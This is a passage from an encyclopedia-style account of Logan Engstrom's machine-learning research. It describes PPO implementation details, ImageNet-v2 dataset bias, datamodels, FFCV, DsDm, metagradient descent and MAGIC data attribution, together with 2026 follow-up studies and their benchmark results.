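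In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine other details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, setting the network's initial weights in a special way and gradually shrinking the training steps. The researchers then tested both algorithms with and without such details on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, averaging each reward over at least 80 trained agents.

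| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" compares two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without implementation details such as reward scaling. PPO is usually run with these details and TRPO without them, and in that comparison PPO scores 501 points higher on Walker2d, 470 higher on Hopper and 220 higher on Humanoid. When neither algorithm uses the details, PPO scores 56 points lower on Walker2d and only 99 and 88 points higher on Hopper and Humanoid. When both use them, TRPO scores higher than PPO on Humanoid.

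Clipping also failed to keep the ratios within their range. Each update starts from the old policy, where every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the first step can move ratios outside the range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm. That fits the results on Humanoid but not on Walker2d, where the difference of 425 points is well outside the margin of error.

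The researchers had the resources to test only four of the nine details in every combination. Others have since run much larger studies, including one with 250,000 agents. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as "part of the algorithm".

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

The other 2020 paper re-examined an apparent weakness of image classifiers. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the old test set, possibly because years of tuning had fitted them to the old images.

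Recht's team had tried to make the sets equally difficult by matching them on selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that a picture fits its label. They estimated this from about ten annotators per picture. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that chance errors in these estimates would not cancel out, because the new candidates came from a raw pool with many poor matches, while the original ImageNet pictures had already passed a filter. If a candidate scores 75%, its true selection frequency is probably lower, whereas that of an ImageNet picture with the same score is probably higher.

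In the paper's simplified model, when each picture has n annotators, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set matches the original and the rest resembles the raw pool. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. If α = β = 2, about 71% of the set (10/14) matches with ten annotators, and about 91% with 40.

The researchers showed each picture in both sets to 40 new annotators. Recht's team had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original set and 73% for the new one. The new annotators' averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new set was harder. For the classifiers the researchers examined, the original drop in accuracy averaged 11.7 points. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

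The last figure depends on the model's assumptions and does not account for some annotators being stricter than others, which might explain more of the drop. The correction also weakened an argument that classifiers had not overfitted to the old test set. Recht's team had found that each additional point of accuracy on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. After the correction, the gain was 1.01 points, plus or minus 0.09, so it was no longer clearly above one.

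## Tracing model behaviour to training data

Around 2022 Engstrom turned from robustness to training data, and he and his co-authors gave a reason in their first paper on the subject, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to know what biases a system has and which correlations it uses, and they cited research suggesting that the answers lie in both the learning algorithm and the training data. That research includes the lab's 2019 paper on non-robust features. If classifiers are fragile because their training images contain fragile patterns, a natural next step is to ask which images led to which model behaviours, though this link between the two papers is an inference.

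### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and Engstrom were equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ICML in 2022, with Guillaume Leclerc and Mądry. They chose one test photograph, trained many models on random subsets of the training set, and recorded each model's output on that photograph. They then fitted a simple function, a datamodel, that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

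g(S) = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over all examples i in S

S is the subset, and the weight θᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. The output f(S) is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, so it is negative when the model makes a mistake. To find the weights, they minimised the average of (g(S) − f(S))² over all the trained models, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. They assumed that each prediction depends on few training examples, so they used a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Using 300,000 trained models without the penalty gave a worse fit than using 10,000 with it.

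A simple case shows why random subsets help with duplicates. Suppose the output is 1 if a training set contains at least one of two identical dog photographs, and 0 otherwise. Across random halves of the data, the best linear fit without the penalty is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each photograph present. This fit correctly predicts that removing both photographs lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5.

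For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images, the researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of the training set. Including models trained on other subset sizes and on a set of satellite images, they trained about four million. They tested the CIFAR10 datamodels on new random halves, training 100 models on each half and averaging their outputs. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. Pooling many test images raises this figure, because some are easy whatever the training set. But the relationship was also close to linear for the individual images they plotted.

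Removing a few chosen pictures from the full set is a harder test, because the datamodels had learned only from random subsets. The researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures from CIFAR10, and the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. They also used datamodels to look for the smallest group whose removal would make models misclassify a given test photograph. For about half of the 300 photographs they tried, removing 250 or fewer training pictures (at most 0.5% of the set) was enough. When they mislabelled training pictures instead of removing them, 35 were enough for half of the test photographs.

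### FFCV

This approach is practical only if each training run takes very little computation. Ilyas and colleagues could train a CIFAR10 model in 17 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). A machine with eight GPUs trained 40,000 models a day, so training 300,000 took the equivalent of about a week on one machine.

Part of the speed came from FFCV, a software library by Leclerc, Ilyas, Engstrom and others. Their 2023 paper, *FFCV*, found that in a standard ImageNet setup the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for images. Reading the whole training set took about 75 seconds, but reading, decoding and cropping the images took 1,200 seconds. With perfect data loading, training could have been up to 30 times as fast.

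The FFCV library stores the dataset in one file that can be read in large blocks. It compiles the image-processing steps into fast machine code and prepares the next images while the GPUs work on the current ones. Using FFCV and other known speedups, the team trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to 75% accuracy on ImageNet in 20 minutes on one eight-GPU machine.

### Choosing text for language models

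Even with fast software, training thousands of large language models to fit a datamodel is impractical. TRAK, a method Park developed with Ilyas and others but not Engstrom, needs only a few trained models and a compressed gradient for each example. It approximates the trained network with a simpler model whose dependence on the data is easier to calculate.

In *DsDm* (2024), Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Mądry used TRAK to choose training text. Developers usually filter web text by human ideas of quality, for example by keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia. The three researchers instead picked target tasks and estimated how much each passage would raise or lower a model's loss on them. Because their datamodels were linear, they could average each passage's weight over the target questions and keep the passages with the lowest averages.

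Engstrom and his colleagues chose from about 217 million passages of web text. Their targets were a reading test, a set of *Jeopardy!* quiz questions and a passage-completion task. They estimated the weights with small models of 125 million parameters, then used the chosen text to train models with up to 1.3 billion. The table shows average accuracy on 15 benchmarks.

| Parameters | How they chose the text | Average accuracy |
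|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | DsDm | 38.3% |
| 1.3 billion | At random | 36.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Removing near-duplicates | 36.4% |
| 1.3 billion | Two filters for similarity to "high quality" text | 35.6% and 35.2% |
| 1.8 billion, twice the compute | At random | 38.3% |

DsDm improved performance as much as doubling the training compute would, not counting the compute used for selection, while the quality filters did slightly worse than random selection. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, it fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Most of the improvement was on benchmarks that resembled the reading and quiz targets, so the result depends on choosing targets well. Some of the useful text looked like junk, including a garbled advertisement for leather sofas.

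Engstrom also gave a tutorial called "Data Attribution at Scale" at ICML in 2024, with Ilyas, Park and Kristian Georgiev.

### Differentiating through training

DsDm relied on approximations of how training uses data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), with Engstrom, Ilyas and Benjamin Chen as equal first authors, introduced a way to calculate the effect of small changes exactly. The method computes the metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's final performance with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of each example.

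Training is a long chain of steps, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). Here sₜ is the state after t steps (the parameters and anything else the training program keeps track of), z is the choice, and hₜ is one update. If φ measures the final model's performance, the chain rule gives

metagradient = sum over t of (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂z)

Each term measures how the choice affects one step and how that step affects the final result. A computer calculates the terms from the last step back to the first, so it needs the training states in reverse order. Storing all the states takes too much space for a large model.

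The researchers' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recomputes the others. In a training run of 1,000 steps, it first saves every hundredth state. To work back through the last hundred steps, it restarts from step 900 and saves every tenth state, then restarts from step 990 and saves every state. It differentiates through those ten steps, deletes their states and moves on to the ten before them. It never holds more than about 30 states, and it runs about four times as many training steps as ordinary training, plus the computation for differentiating. The recomputed states must match the originals exactly, so the program has to repeat every random choice, such as the order of the examples.

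With standard training methods, many metagradients were useless even when computed exactly. They were infinite or pointed in unhelpful directions, because a tiny change to the data could greatly alter the course of training. The researchers therefore looked for "metasmooth" training methods, in which the effect of a change varies gradually. To measure this, they trained a model three times: with no change to the data, with a small change, and with a change twice as large. They then checked whether the second half of the change moved the parameters in the same directions as the first. Wider networks helped, as did scaling down the final outputs and moving a standard rescaling step earlier in each layer. These modifications slightly reduced accuracy.

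### Results of metagradient descent

Metagradient descent uses metagradients to improve a choice about training step by step, much as ordinary training improves a model's parameters. To select data, Engstrom and colleagues started with a random selection and calculated whether more of each example would raise or lower the loss on a target task. They then took a random share of the examples, added one copy of each example that would lower the loss and removed one copy of each that would raise it. They retrained the model and repeated the process.

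They tried this on the smallest version of DataComp, a competition to choose captioned web pictures for a fixed training program. They improved on the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had improved on using all the data. They also selected instructions and answers for fine-tuning (further training) Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 36.7%, against 35.2% for both the full data and an earlier selection method called LESS. On a broad knowledge test, it was 42.5%, against 41.2% for the full data and 41.8% for LESS. These gains are small, and the method showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target questions.

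LESS may also be a weak standard for judging whether a method finds relevant skills. It picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target task. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity depends more on the format of the answers than on the task. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. Kim and colleagues did not test metagradients, which also measure an example's effect through later training steps.

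Metagradients can also tune the learning rate, the size of each training step. Starting from a constant rate, metagradient descent took 50 rounds to find a schedule for CIFAR10 that matched the best of more than 1,000 standard schedules. This comparison makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each round requires several training runs and can't start until the previous one ends, whereas a developer can test the standard schedules in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues advised against using metagradients for such well-studied settings. They also showed that someone who can alter a small part of the training data could use metagradients to reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than earlier methods could.

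### MAGIC

A month later, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY for data attribution in *MAGIC*. Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. A datamodel predicts the average over such models. Ilyas and Engstrom instead asked how one particular model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. They fixed all the randomness, so that the result depended only on the weight wᵢ of each training example. A weight of 1 includes the example and a weight of 0 removes it.

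They computed the metagradient once, with all the weights at 1, and assumed that the output changes in a straight line from there:

predicted change = −(sum of the metagradients of the removed examples)

Suppose the output is the loss on a test photograph, and two training examples have metagradients of −0.02 and 0.05. Removing the first should raise the loss by 0.02, removing the second should lower it by 0.05, and removing both should lower it by the difference, 0.03. The same metagradient predicts the effect of removing any other subset, without retraining.

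To test such predictions, researchers retrain the model repeatedly, each time without a different random group of examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. If a method predicts losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 for three training sets, and the retrained models have losses of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.54, the method has ranked the last two in the wrong order and its LDS is 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing would score 0 on average.

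With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a CIFAR10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. For a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, its LDS was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. EK-FAC approximates the effect of each example from the final model. Part of the gap may come from the test, since neither existing method was designed to follow the random choices of a single training run. MAGIC also closely predicted the size of the losses, which the LDS does not measure.

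The straight-line assumption works less well as the changes get larger, and MAGIC's scores were lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. MAGIC probably also handles duplicates poorly. If either of two identical photographs is enough to teach the model something, both can have metagradients near zero, and MAGIC would then wrongly predict that removing both changes little.

MAGIC is also limited by computation, because each output to be explained, or query, takes three to five times as much as training the model once. For one query on CIFAR10, TRAK and EK-FAC still took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But their computation barely grows with the number of queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to it.

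### Tests and extensions in 2026

Several groups tested or extended MAGIC in 2026 without Engstrom, though Ilyas took part in two of the studies. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI software, released the first open-source version. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) largely repeated one of the original experiments, fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Using 400 retrained models, they measured an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC, compared with 0.387 for the best of three methods that need less computation. Their library can also store states in a different way from REPLAY, using less computation but more disk space.

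The original language-model experiments all started from already trained models. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tried to attribute its behaviour to data from all 30,518 training steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the program worked backwards through training. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, while the largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the attribution scores were infinite or undefined.

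Lee and colleagues then capped the metagradient to keep the numbers finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. With just 12 retrained models for each of two runs, they could not distinguish this from chance. The LDS was much higher over short stretches of training, reaching 0.90 to 0.99 with large batches of examples at each step, although it fell to −0.08 in a test with 400 steps. They also changed the batch size when they changed the number of steps, so the length of the stretch may not be the only cause of the difference. In a larger model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four 100-step stretches they tested.

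These results are consistent with Ilyas and Engstrom's warning that MAGIC needs smooth training, and they show how hard that condition can be to meet. When Lee and colleagues tried to stabilise the full run with stronger damping, the model failed to learn the arithmetic task. They also found that the rankings of individual pieces of text were almost unrelated between runs with different random starts, with correlations below 0.1. The broad pattern was more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts repeatedly having the largest effects, both helpful and harmful. A MAGIC score from one training run may therefore be a poor guide to the value of the same text in another.

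In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), including Ilyas, tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries. One backward pass through training can measure any weighted mixture of queries, so they measured a small number of mixtures and estimated the individual results from them. SPELL is their method for predicting the effects of removing data. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

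| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR10 classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other shortcuts tested at these budgets, but cutting the number of passes by 80% still reduced accuracy by about half.

Others have used metagradients to decide what data to collect or emphasise. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC to choose which tasks people should demonstrate to robots next. The robots did better than when experienced roboticists chose the demonstrations.

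Ilyas's company, Hiddenweights, has applied metagradient descent to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each of 155,577 human comparisons between pairs of answers, to improve a reward model's judgement of science, mathematics and coding answers. The model's loss on new comparisons was 0.578, compared with 0.619 when they used TRAK to select the data. The loss was 15% lower than with equal weights, which implies that equal weights gave a loss of about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives both answers in every pair the same chance of being preferred.

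Driss and colleagues often divided training into 10 or 20 segments and differentiated through one at a time, which also let them update the weights more frequently. Segments of only a step or so made the results much worse.
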